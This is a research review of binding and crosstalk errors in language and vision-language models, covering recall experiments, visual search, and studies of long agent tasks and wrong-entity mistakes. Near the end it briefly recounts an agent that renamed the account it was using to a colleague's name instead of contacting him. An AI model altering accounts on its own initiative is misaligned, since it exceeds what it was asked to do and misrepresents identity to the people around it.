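These results resemble the gap that Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari found for names and tasks, but repeated competitors don't fully explain the failures. In a larger set of runs, Qwen2.5-3B scored 99.9 percent with 128 tokens of filler and 11 percent with 256, even though the filler repeated the competing value twelve times at both lengths. When the filler was a single repeated token, the model scored 3 percent at 128 tokens, often because its output was not one of the possible values.

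Restating the correct pair every 128 tokens almost eliminated the errors in some tests. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. On the first-value task at the same distance, its accuracy rose from 0 to 76 percent. Restatement made almost no difference to Llama-3.2-3B on that task at 2,048 tokens, where the model had often stopped giving any of the possible values.

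This remedy both repeats the answer and places it closer to the question, so the experiment can't show which change matters. Karim and colleagues designed controls that restate irrelevant or wrong information but reported results only for the correct restatements. The method also requires someone to know in advance which fact the model will need.

Karim and colleagues' first-value results contrast with those of Chattaraj and Raj, who found that models recalled first values better than latest ones. The two findings need not conflict, because Karim and colleagues tested much smaller models and filled the text with copies of a competing value.

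A gap between what a probe can read and what a model answers can also arise without a list of entities, so it does not by itself show crosstalk between entities in the prompt. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters factual questions about the world. In a substantial share of failures, the first token of the right answer was readable in the middle layers, but another token had a higher final score. Raising the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers gave it the highest score in most failures for most of the models, but most of the complete answers were still wrong.

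Models that process images show a related pattern. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) tested models on reading text from images and found that they attended more to the relevant part of the image even when they answered incorrectly. *MMLongCite* (2025) reports that high attention to the evidence was necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. Neither result shows what goes wrong after the model attends to the evidence.

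### Limited capacity or poor selection

Gong's sequences contain 24 letters whether N is 1 or 6. People may need to hold only the last N letters in mind, but a transformer can attend to the whole sequence at every N. A decline in performance as N rises is therefore not a direct measure of how many items a vector can hold.

*M³Eval* (2026) varied N and the number of different symbols separately in a video-based N-back task. Models did not get worse as N grew, but their accuracy dropped sharply as the number of different symbols increased. This fits the crosstalk hypothesis better than the decline with N that Gong reported. However, many of the models scored only slightly above chance, which would hide a small effect of N.

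Vector width is unlikely to be the limit for letters. By the earlier rule for random vectors, 4,096 dimensions can hold 67 letters from an alphabet of 20 with a total error of at most 1 percent, and a sequence has only 24 letters.

Gong's small trained networks are stronger evidence. A two-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream reached a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N from 1 to 6, while the narrowest pretrained model, which has 512 dimensions, did far worse.

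Two layers are enough because the first can copy the target letter into the current letter's residual stream, and the second can then compare the two directly. The vector needs to hold only two letters, however long the sequence is. 128 dimensions are just enough to hold two letters, by the same rule for random vectors.

A single layer without a residual stream can't work this way. Its output is a weighted average of the letters, and an average with fixed weights can't show whether two letters are equal. When Gong forced such models to attend to exactly the current letter and the target, d′ stayed within 0.07 of zero. The attention weights have to depend on whether the letters match, not just on their positions.

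How a network represents position also matters. Two-layer models failed at every N if they had no position information or only a bias that steadily reduces attention with distance. Such a bias can favour the most recent copy of a letter but can't single out a copy exactly three positions back.

Gong's experiments with other designs show what a storage limit looks like. An LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps its memory in a fixed-size vector, solved the task at every N with 512 dimensions, but with 32 dimensions its d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as N rose. An input-dependent recurrent design related to Mamba declined even with 512 dimensions, so size alone was not always enough.

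The pretrained transformers therefore seem to suffer from crosstalk because of how they learned to retrieve letters. They combine information about several letters, although selecting one first would work much better. During training, searching for repeated words often helps, while checking that a repetition is exactly three positions back rarely does. That would explain why their heads readily find copies of a letter but their answers make little use of the distance. It would also explain why larger models can benefit more from removing competing letters, even though chance crosstalk should shrink as vectors get wider.

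Results from newer models support this view, although the tests differ. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-8B, on ten memory tasks. All scored close to perfect, including on N-back up to N = 3, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. Qwen3-8B is similar in size to Qwen2.5-7B, which had a d′ of only 1.53 at N = 2 in Gong's test. However, the newer test could have been much easier if it contained fewer lures.

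The tasks also included reciting digits in reverse order. The results on this task conflict with *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs*, which found that 15 frontier models repeated digits in order almost perfectly but failed badly at reversing them. The models could read the digits equally well in both conditions, so the reversal itself must have caused the difficulty.

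## Experiments with images of several objects

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are most likely to mix up objects that share a colour or a shape. In 2024, leading models searched crowded images perfectly when the target had a unique colour, but they often failed when the other objects shared one of its features. The best models of 2026 mostly pass such tests, and researchers have trained smaller models to avoid many of these errors by handling objects one at a time. The interference in these experiments seems to begin in attention.

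Images allow a cleaner test than text because an image of a given size can take up the same number of tokens however many objects it shows, whereas each added customer makes a text longer. Experimenters can also keep the number of objects fixed and change only how many features they share. For example, nine objects can each have a different colour and a different shape, or they can combine three colours with three shapes. Neither the number of objects nor the length of the input can explain a difference in accuracy between these two images.

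People make similar errors when they see several objects too briefly to attend to each one. They may report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle, an error that psychologists call an illusory conjunction.

### Search, counting and description

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two kinds of visual search. In the easy kind, the models looked for a green circle among red circles, and all four had perfect accuracy with up to 50 distractors. In the hard kind, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target. Accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and dropped substantially as the number of objects grew.

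The models also counted up to about five objects accurately and did much worse with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. A model can't swap the colours of identical objects, so the counting errors must come partly from difficulty telling objects apart.

The third task, describing every object in a scene, tested binding more directly. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of confusion by counting "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up the features in this triplet might report a yellow X. Descriptions contained more errors in scenes with more triplets and in scenes with more objects.

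Newer models have largely solved the search problem at this scale. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini were close to chance at 50 and 54 percent, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 98 percent. GPT-5.5 wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each added letter when the target was present. Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote about five tokens in total, so long written reasoning isn't always necessary.

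### Position codes in images

Language models can link a name to an attribute by their place in a list. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B does something similar with an object's place in an image. They gave the model an image and a caption that described all but one of the objects, and the model had to describe the remaining one. Attention heads in layers 18 to 21 located that object, and heads in layers 21 to 27 used the location to retrieve its colour and shape. When the researchers swapped the position codes of two objects in the later layers, the model usually reported the other object's colour.

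When the objects shared more features, these position codes were weaker and accuracy was lower. To test whether the weak codes caused the errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced the last token's vector in layer 18 with an average vector from other images. In those images, the objects shared fewer features and the missing object was in the same place.

| Objects in the image | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, vector replaced |
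|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. But it also gave the model the missing object's location, so the gain doesn't prove that a blurred code caused all of those errors. With 16 objects, the model still failed 30 percent of the time even with the location, which suggests that it also had difficulty retrieving the features. The researchers leave open why shared features weaken the position codes.

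### From overlapping codes to misdirected attention

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, propose that models' trouble with images of several objects starts with how they represent each object. A model could give every combination, such as "green L", its own unrelated vector, or it could build the vector from reusable parts for "green" and "L". Reusable parts help a model understand new combinations, but they also make the vector for a green L similar to the vectors for a green T and a red L.

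To find out which scheme models use, the researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B one letter at a time, in four colours, four shapes and 81 positions. They averaged the vectors for each of the 16 combinations of colour and shape and measured how similar the averages were. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from reusable parts and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from unrelated vectors.

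If two objects that share one feature count as half similar, a code made purely of reusable parts would also have a correlation of 0.63 with the other pattern, so the second figure is not evidence for a mixture of the two schemes. Gemma 3 12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B also fitted the reusable-parts pattern better, though Gemma's correlation with it was only 0.62.

Objects that share features with the target can draw attention away from it. Suppose an attention head is searching for a green L among 49 other letters, and each matching feature adds 3 to a letter's attention score. If none of the other letters is green or an L, the target receives 89 percent of the attention weight. If 33 of them share one feature with the target, its weight falls to 37 percent, although the number of letters is the same.

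The head can also retrieve misleading information when the image contains no green L. If it attends equally to green Ts and red Ls, the average of their vectors contains "green", "red", "L" and "T". A green L and a red T would give the same average if each vector contained only the object's color and letter.

Haputhanthri and colleagues measured attention in images with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target. The researchers conclude that this interference causes binding errors, but the measurement averages over images and doesn't compare correct answers with wrong ones. Any search by colour and shape would direct some attention to partial matches, even when it succeeds.

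Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, measured the vector for each coloured shape in images of single objects, then tested three models on images of 2 to 40 objects. Accuracy fell as the most similar distractor's vector became more similar to the target's, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present. These correlations are based on averages over groups of trials, so single answers would be much harder to predict. Images with more objects are also more likely to contain a close match, so the number of objects may explain part of the relationship.

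In a second task, the models chose which of several colours was closest to a given one. Savietto and colleagues could predict the models' choices 70 to 75 percent of the time from the overlap between colour vectors, but ordinary differences in hue predicted them about as well. The overlap predicted the models' confidence clearly better than hue did.

One result goes against a simple overlap account. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave the same images to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models without reasoning. The task was to find a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares. Replacing some of these distractors with blue circles left fewer objects that shared a color or shape with the target. This made the search easier for people, but the models made more errors.

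Zhang and colleagues suggest that people first ignore everything blue and then check the remaining shapes, whereas the models process the image in a single pass. The models' error rates reached 40 to 50 percent in the hardest searches, close to what guessing would produce. Many of these errors occurred because the models gave the same answer to almost every crowded image, so not all of them reflect wrong combinations of features.

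### Handling objects one at a time

A model can avoid comparing all the objects at once by pointing to them in turn. The Molmo models learn to write the coordinates of each object before they answer. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Molmo-7B's attention moves from object to object as it writes, although its training never specified where it should attend. Attention matched the written coordinates most closely in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates, and this effect was also strongest in layer 19.

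The replacements also showed that the model keeps track of its progress. When the researchers moved its attention to an object later in the sequence, it continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When they moved its attention back to an object it had already counted, it continued with the objects it had not yet counted.

To test whether pointing to objects improves accuracy, researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 search images with 50 objects each. One version answered directly, and the other first wrote each object's coordinates, shape and colour. Both were nearly perfect when the image contained one target, even for combinations of colour and letter that had not been targets in training. Only the version that wrote coordinates stayed accurate when the image contained more targets, even though the extra targets should have made the task easier.

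The direct version had therefore learned a shortcut. It may have looked for a single odd object, which would fail with many targets. But its near-perfect score with one target shows that a single pass can handle 50 objects with shared features under familiar conditions, so these errors don't reflect a fixed limit on how many objects the model can represent.

Counting gave a similar result. After training on images with at most 10 objects, the pointing version could count 11 to 15 objects, while the direct version's accuracy on those images fell to zero. This is weaker evidence about binding, because the direct version had never been trained to give an answer above 10. On photographs, both versions did poorly even with numbers they had trained on, though pointing still helped with larger numbers.

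The researchers also tested which part of the procedure matters. Versions that wrote dots instead of coordinates, or described each object before locating it, did worse than the version that gave the location first. Extra output alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. The training was essential, because the original model did very badly when it was only told to point. Campbell and colleagues had also asked their models to describe each object before answering the search question, and the models still made mistakes.

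Pointing takes longer as the number of objects grows, and Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that researchers could write suitable training examples for every kind of task. Adding visual structure to images can also help. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025), it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's search score in 3D scenes from 0.80 to 0.86.

### Similar objects in photographs

Photographs are more typical than coloured letters of the images that people give to models. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 9,580 questions about 524 photographs. The photographs contain groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars, cups or people, and a question might be what colour the leftmost car is. An answer counted as misbinding if it was wrong for the target but right for another object in the group.

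The five open models made this error on 19.8 percent of questions on average, and the two commercial ones on 7.6 percent. The researchers then cropped the images around the target for a subset of the questions and reworded them to match:

| Model | Misbinding, all questions | Subset, whole image | Subset, cropped image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.0% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 19.0% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
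| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18.6% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.7% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 9.3% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.8% | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Cropping more than halved LLaVA-1.5's error but barely changed InternVL3's. Since the crop removes most of the other objects, many of the remaining errors may be misread colours that happen to match another object's. Some could also come from parts of neighbouring objects left in the crop. The misbinding rate therefore probably overstates how often a model takes an attribute from another object.

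About 81 percent of the misbinding errors matched an object right next to the target, which is more than chance would predict. If each object were the target equally often, a model that picked another object at random would pick a neighbour about 60 percent of the time. This rate is high because most groups contain only three objects.

Xu and colleagues also asked the open models to list the objects and their attributes before answering, which helps only if the model can make an accurate list. Listing reduced misbinding from 14.0 to 9.7 percent in InternVL3, but LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy fell from 54 to 32 percent.

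### Before or after attention

The image experiments suggest that interference occurs in attention, whereas Gong located it after attention in the letter task. The results are more alike than these conclusions, because when the model wrongly reported a match in the letter task, it had also usually attended to a competing letter. This is similar to a model attending to a green T while looking for a green L.

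The tasks also require different kinds of selection. In visual search, the model has to find an object by its features, so objects that share some of those features attract attention, whereas the letter task defines the target by position. None of these studies erased the distractors' features from an image while holding attention fixed. Doing so would show how much interference remains after attention.

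The pairings could also be lost before the language part of the model begins its search. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, tested this in DINOv2-Large, a network that turns images into vectors. Their images contained 18 objects built from six colours and six shapes. A probe that could attend to the vectors for all parts of the image recovered 92 percent of the information about which combinations of colour and shape were present. The best probe on the single vector that summarises the image recovered 49 percent, and a linear probe on that vector recovered 14 percent.

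So squeezing many objects into one vector makes their pairings hard to recover, as the crosstalk hypothesis predicts. But vision-language models usually receive the full set of vectors, in which the pairings are nearly intact. The confusion is therefore more likely to arise when the model searches those vectors. However, Huang and colleagues tested only the image network, and a probe can recover pairings that a model fails to use.

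### What images leave out

An object's colour and shape appear together in the same part of an image, so the model can use their location to link them. In a text, the model first has to work out whose address "9 Oak Road" is. These image tests also show everything at once, so they don't test whether a model would use an outdated address, repeat its own earlier mistake or lose track of an entity over tens of thousands of tokens.

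Processing items one at a time also becomes harder in a long session. A model can point to 50 letters before answering one question, but an agent can't review thousands of facts before every action. It has to choose which customers to check, and it may already confuse one customer with another when it chooses.

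## What studies of long agent tasks show

Agents often fail on long tasks more than their results on short ones would predict. The studies that separate possible causes trace the extra failures mainly to mistakes in the agent's own earlier work and to trouble resuming a task after working on others. None of these studies varies the number of similar entities while keeping text length and the number of steps fixed, so they do not show how often an agent confuses two entities because it has too many to keep apart.

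### How much decline to expect

Suppose a coding agent has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each one 80 percent of the time. By the pⁿ rule for constant per-step reliability, it will complete all four 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). In this null model, a longer task only adds more chances to fail.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, use the four-repair example to define a measure of any further decline. If the agent completes all four repairs only 10 percent of the time, accumulated chance cannot explain the whole shortfall. Their horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the expected success rate divided by the observed one:

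Γ = ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41

A residual of zero means the null model is sufficient, and a negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it noticed and repaired its own mistakes.

To find the expected rate, researchers run the same agent on each stage separately, with all earlier stages already completed correctly, and multiply the success rates. They have to multiply within each task before averaging over tasks. If an agent always succeeds at the repairs in half of its tasks and succeeds at 60 percent of those in the other half, its expected rate on four-repair tasks is 56 percent. Multiplying its average success rate of 80 percent per repair would give only 41 percent, and this underestimate could hide a real decline.

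The residual's meaning also depends on what the agent sees at the start of each stage. If each separate stage begins with an empty conversation, crosstalk from accumulated text will increase the residual. If the agent keeps the full conversation, crosstalk will lower both the expected and observed rates, and the residual may not reflect it. Damaged files and lost instructions can also produce a positive residual, so Peng and colleagues treat it as a reason for further experiments rather than an explanation.

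### Mistakes in inherited code

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, nearly all with three bugs per chain. On average, the models solved 58.9 percent of the bugs when the code already contained the correct fixes for all earlier bugs, but only 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

This is a success rate per bug, so the null model doesn't explain the drop. Crosstalk from a long conversation doesn't explain it either, because the agent started a new conversation for each bug. Keeping the conversation left the average almost unchanged at 36.9 percent, and it helped GPT-5.5:

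| GPT-5.5's starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Its own code, new conversation | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Its own code, same conversation | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |

On average, the models solved every bug in 20.0 percent of the chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0 percent when they continued from their own code. The horizon residual is therefore ln(20.0/17.0) ≈ 0.16. An agent that fixes the earlier bugs correctly does nearly as well on the later ones as it would from correct code, so most of the damage comes from incorrect earlier fixes.

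The large drop per bug comes from chains in which something has already gone wrong. The figures imply that in the chains GPT-5.5 did not complete, it solved the third bug about 68 percent of the time when it started from correct code, but only about 7 percent of the time when it started from its own code. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the tests for a later bug can depend on code that an earlier fix should have added. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to one file, earlier changes that did too little outnumbered those that did too much by about nine to one.

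They also counted 318 of 663 later failures as "chain errors", meaning bugs that the same model solved when it started from correct code. That number probably overstates the effect of earlier mistakes. An agent's results vary between attempts, so it would solve some bugs in one condition and fail them in the other by chance.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap in longer projects. Agents had to complete 98 development goals across seven software projects. They scored above 80 percent when they attempted each goal separately, but the best score in continuous work was 38.03 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The agents kept adding new features at a steady rate but broke more and more of the existing ones, and the unrepaired faults eventually stalled their progress. Both the code and the agent's history accumulate in continuous work, so this comparison can't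 separate the effects of poor memory from those of a faulty codebase.

### Step count and context length

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of text length, using 10,664 runs by nine models on tasks with 2 to 32 steps. In one task, the model had to track several account balances, and in another, follow one variable among distractors. A curve of the form pⁿ fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

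Three of the four tasks came in three versions that used the same operations. In the ordinary version, the model received one instruction per turn and saw the whole conversation. In the second, it saw only the most recent turns and a carried-over state. In the third, it received all the instructions in a single prompt. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 36 percent in the ordinary version, 50 percent with the shortened conversation and 33 percent with the single prompt.

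Cutting off old turns did not help, and Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, rather than context length. The experiment does not establish this, because cutting old turns removed earlier reasoning that the model may have needed along with irrelevant text. In the other two versions, more steps still meant more text, so neither shows which caused the decline.

On the fourth task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool to discover each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87 percent of chains with eight links and 13 percent of chains with 16. If its per-step reliability had stayed the same, it would have succeeded on about 76 percent (0.87²) of the longer chains, so its reliability must have fallen, though not necessarily because links interfered with one another. Across the study, 21 percent of runs contained output that the system could not parse as a valid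 action, and such output became more common as tasks grew longer. Qwen2.5-7B did better on longer chains, succeeding on 7 percent with four links and 33 percent with 16.

The models, which include GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, are also small or old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are unreliable too. The study reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and predicts 42 percent success after eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2 percent. Averaging separate predictions for each model and task could give a much higher figure, because the most reliable combinations would dominate, but Mittal describes a different calculation.

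### Earlier tasks in the same session

A long session can also contain many unrelated tasks. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in a row without clearing the conversation or the agents' own files. In the coding tests, they restored the project's code to the correct starting point before each task, so the agents' earlier patches could not cause the kind of damage found in ChainSWE.

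On average, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within 1.7 percentage points and GPT-5.4 within 0.3 points of their success rates on separate tasks. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Results became less consistent even when the averages barely changed. The share of coding tasks that GPT-5.4 solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points, although its average success rate fell by only 0.2 points.

Keeping more of the old text made performance worse. The agents normally summarised older history as it approached a limit of 200,000 tokens. With a limit of a million, they kept up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, and their success rates on the coding tasks were lower than on separate tasks by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Because the tasks and their order stayed the same, this is better evidence that accumulated text does harm than a decline over a session would be.

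Crosstalk is only one possible reason. The agents also put less work into each task, and an agent that skips checks will make more mistakes even if it remembers everything perfectly. They wrote 20 to 60 percent fewer tokens than when they did the tasks separately, and on coding tasks they inspected 24 to 32 percent fewer files. On assistant tasks, the reduction began with the second task, long before the context window was full.

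Agents also reused tools that contained hidden errors. In one session, an agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks. Across the three models, tasks that relied on scripts with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for scripts that checked whether they had retrieved every record. An agent using a script with a fixed limit could fail to find the right customer, or settle on a similar one, without any confusion in its memory.

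An agent may also have to leave a task unfinished and return to it later. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 coding tasks. An agent completed each task twice, once without interruption and once in a session with four other unfinished tasks. Each task had its own copy of the code, so work on one could not damage another. The typical interrupted session had 22 requests and 15 switches between tasks.

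All seven agents did worse when interrupted, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5 to 41.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol from 52.5 to 38.0 percent. These models are newer than the ones that barely declined in *No Reset*, but they had to find the requirements of one task in a conversation about five. In *No Reset*, each request was complete in itself and the agent could ignore most of the old text.

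Chang and colleagues found agents that confused the requirements of different tasks and others that lost track of their progress. One agent, while preparing its final submission, planned to collect changes from several tasks instead of only the one requested. Another added a later feature but left an earlier requirement unfinished. The first error resembles entity confusion, but the second could happen with a single task, and the overall loss in performance combines both.

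The loss averaged 8.1 points when the interrupting tasks changed files in the same folders as the main task and 14.9 points when they did not. If similarity caused most of the interference, the loss should have been larger when the tasks shared folders. The agent may have learned something useful from working in nearby files, which could outweigh any confusion. The two groups also contained different main tasks, so the difference may not be due to the interruptions at all.

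Removing the other tasks' history closed much of the gap. When a filter removed history irrelevant to the current task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate in interrupted sessions rose from 31.5 to 42.5 percent, compared with 45.5 percent without interruption. Interrupted sessions used 4.5 to 11 times as many tokens as uninterrupted ones, and the filter both removed competing requirements and shortened the text, so we can't tell which change helped.

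### Counts of wrong-entity errors

The clearest counts of entity confusion come from short tasks. Babu and Indukuri gave five models 60 office tasks, such as sending an email or rescheduling a meeting. When the models had to act without asking questions, they chose the wrong person, event or document in 24 to 26 percent of runs, but never the wrong tool.

Ambiguity explains most of these errors. With the simplest method, 65 of the 78 wrong actions came from two groups of tasks. In the first, the right calendar event depended on timing. In the second, nothing in the request or the records identified a single correct target, so any action counted as an error. The models made no mistakes in tasks with nearly identical records or easily confused customer accounts, where crosstalk should have been strongest. The tasks were short, though, so the models may never have reached a memory limit.

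The way a search tool presents its results can matter more than the number of similar records. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva. The researchers varied whether a second matching reservation existed and how much of it the search revealed. They ran 16 tasks of this type on 36 earlier agents and on three of the newest Claude and GPT models, and measured how often each agent went ahead without asking:

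| Search result | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Only one match exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two exist, but only the first appears | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first appears with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both appear | 20% | 0% |

Showing agents the second record made most of them stop, even though crosstalk between two very similar records should make a mistake more likely. The most dangerous case was when the agent saw only one record and had no reason to suspect that another existed.

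Zhao and colleagues then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a standard customer-service test. When the search returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. In a log, these errors would look the same as the case of Ann and Pete, with the right tool used on the wrong customer, but here the search had given the agents the wrong record.

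The errors Zhu and colleagues counted are closer to a failure of binding, because the agents had observed the correct entity and then attributed the wrong information to it. In telecom support tasks, 54 percent of Qwen3-32B's runs and 27 percent of Llama-3.3-70B's contained at least one claim that the chosen entity's own records did not support. All of these claims used a value from another entity. Mixtral-8x7B made unsupported claims in 12 percent of its runs on the same tasks, but none used a value from another entity.

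In airline tasks, 26 percent of Qwen's unsupported claims used values from another entity, while none of the other three models' did. Differences this large on the same tasks suggest that how a model writes its final answer matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues did not vary the number of entities, so the counts don't show whether more entities would have caused more errors.

### What failure analyses classify

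Most analyses of failed runs have no separate category for entity confusion. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) groups more than sixty error categories from 27 papers into six clusters, including tool errors, planning failures and decline over long tasks. If an agent entered Ann's address for Pete's parcel, the mistake would count as an incorrect argument value, as would a misspelt date or an invented order number.

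Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs back to the first mistake that contributed to the failure:

| First mistake | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% |
| Invented fact, result or input | 26% |
| Misread or ignored observation | 11% |
| Faulty handover between agents | 8% |
| Faulty tool or interface | 7% |
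| Defective task description | 4% |
| Problem in an external system | 1% |

A value taken from the wrong entity would fit best under misread observations, though an annotator could also call it an invention. If all such errors were labeled as misread observations, entity confusion would have started at most 11 percent of these failures. The labels are uncertain because a language model assigned them, and Wang and colleagues have not measured how closely they match human annotators' labels.

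Half of the first mistakes occurred within the first 18 percent of the run. Errors caused by a growing number of entities should come later, when the agent has more of them to keep apart. But an agent that gets stuck after a mistake makes its run longer, so the mistake falls earlier as a percentage of the run.

In 72 percent of the failed runs, the agents received evidence that contradicted the mistake before they gave their final answer, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. The information they needed was therefore usually available, as in the recall experiments where a probe finds the right answer but the model gives another. However, the agents' first error was usually a decision or something they made up, which they then failed to reconsider.

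The label "wrong person" can be misleading about why an agent failed. In one case, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. Instead of finding his account, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. The failure began with a bad plan rather than with the agent mixing up two people's details.

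Other recent studies record a few cases of entity confusion. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes one case in which an agent assigned a personnel case to the wrong person, and another in which an agent could not find an existing incident and created a new one. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, lists "fine-grained entity substitution" as one of six error types, separate from confusion about timing. *OptionWorld* (2026), which tests personal assistants over several simulated weeks, attributes 6.4 percent of problems to faulty tracking or updating of a task's state, but that category is too broad to serve as a count of entity mix-ups.

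### An experiment that would isolate entity confusion

*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) has part of the design needed to test entity confusion. Its agents fill gaps in a plan with 35 slots, choosing from 25 candidates for each gap, and the researchers vary the number of gaps separately from the number of misleading candidates. But the misleading candidates are only bad choices for a gap, whereas a test of entity confusion needs each competing value to be the correct answer for another entity.

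A customer-service session would meet that requirement. Every session could have 200 steps and 60,000 tokens, while the number of customers varied between 4, 16 and 64. With fewer customers, the agent would handle more orders for each. In every session, the correct address would appear the same number of times before each scored action and at the same distance from it, and the request would identify the customer unambiguously. The experimenters would also correct any mistake before the next scored action, so that one error could not cause another.

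The addresses should be equally plausible, and each should belong to only one customer, so that the experimenters can trace a wrong address to its source. Some customers would also move during the session. The experimenters could then count addresses from other customers separately from outdated addresses and invented ones. The customers would have similar names and orders in half of the sessions and clearly different ones in the other half.

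If accumulated chance explains the failures, the error rate per action should be the same with 4 customers as with 64. If crosstalk explains them, the agent should use other customers' addresses more often as the number of customers grows, and mostly those of customers who resemble the right one. Misplaced attention would produce the same pattern, so to tell the two apart, the experimenters would have to repeat the test on an open model and erase the other customers' addresses from its activations while holding its attention fixed.

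The experiment would need many actions because good agents rarely make such mistakes. Each condition would need about 2,300 independent scored actions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the error rate from 1 to 2 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Actions within one session are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher.

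## Predicting and improving reliability as context grows

An agent that recalls each fact correctly 99 percent of the time may still fail half of the decisions that depend on 50 facts. Reliability drops further if recall falls as entities accumulate, although the curves describing this fall come from small models. Of the remedies tested on agents, running lookups in program code and keeping a checked record of current facts gave the most consistent gains. Splitting work among several agents helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and summarising the history often lowered success. Most of these studies scored whole tasks and did not count wrong-entity errors, so a higher success rate may not mean fewer of them.

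### Decisions that need several facts

Suppose a decision needs m facts and the agent recalls each one with probability p. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that the probability J of recalling all of them has these limits:

max(0, 1 − m(1 − p)) ≤ J ≤ p

The lower limit on J, the probability that an agent recalls all the facts a decision needs, comes from adding up the failure probabilities. With 50 facts, each recalled 99 percent of the time, these add up to 0.5, so at most half of the decisions can contain a failed recall. The upper limit holds because an agent can't recall all the facts more often than it recalls any one of them. J therefore lies between 0.50 and 0.99. If the errors are independent, J is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

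The agent's true success rate depends on how the errors cluster. If each failed decision misses exactly one fact, the agent fails half the time. If all the errors fall in the same 1 percent of decisions, it succeeds 99 percent of the time. Errors clustered strongly in Chattaraj and Raj's overwriting tests, where whole replies tended to succeed or fail together.

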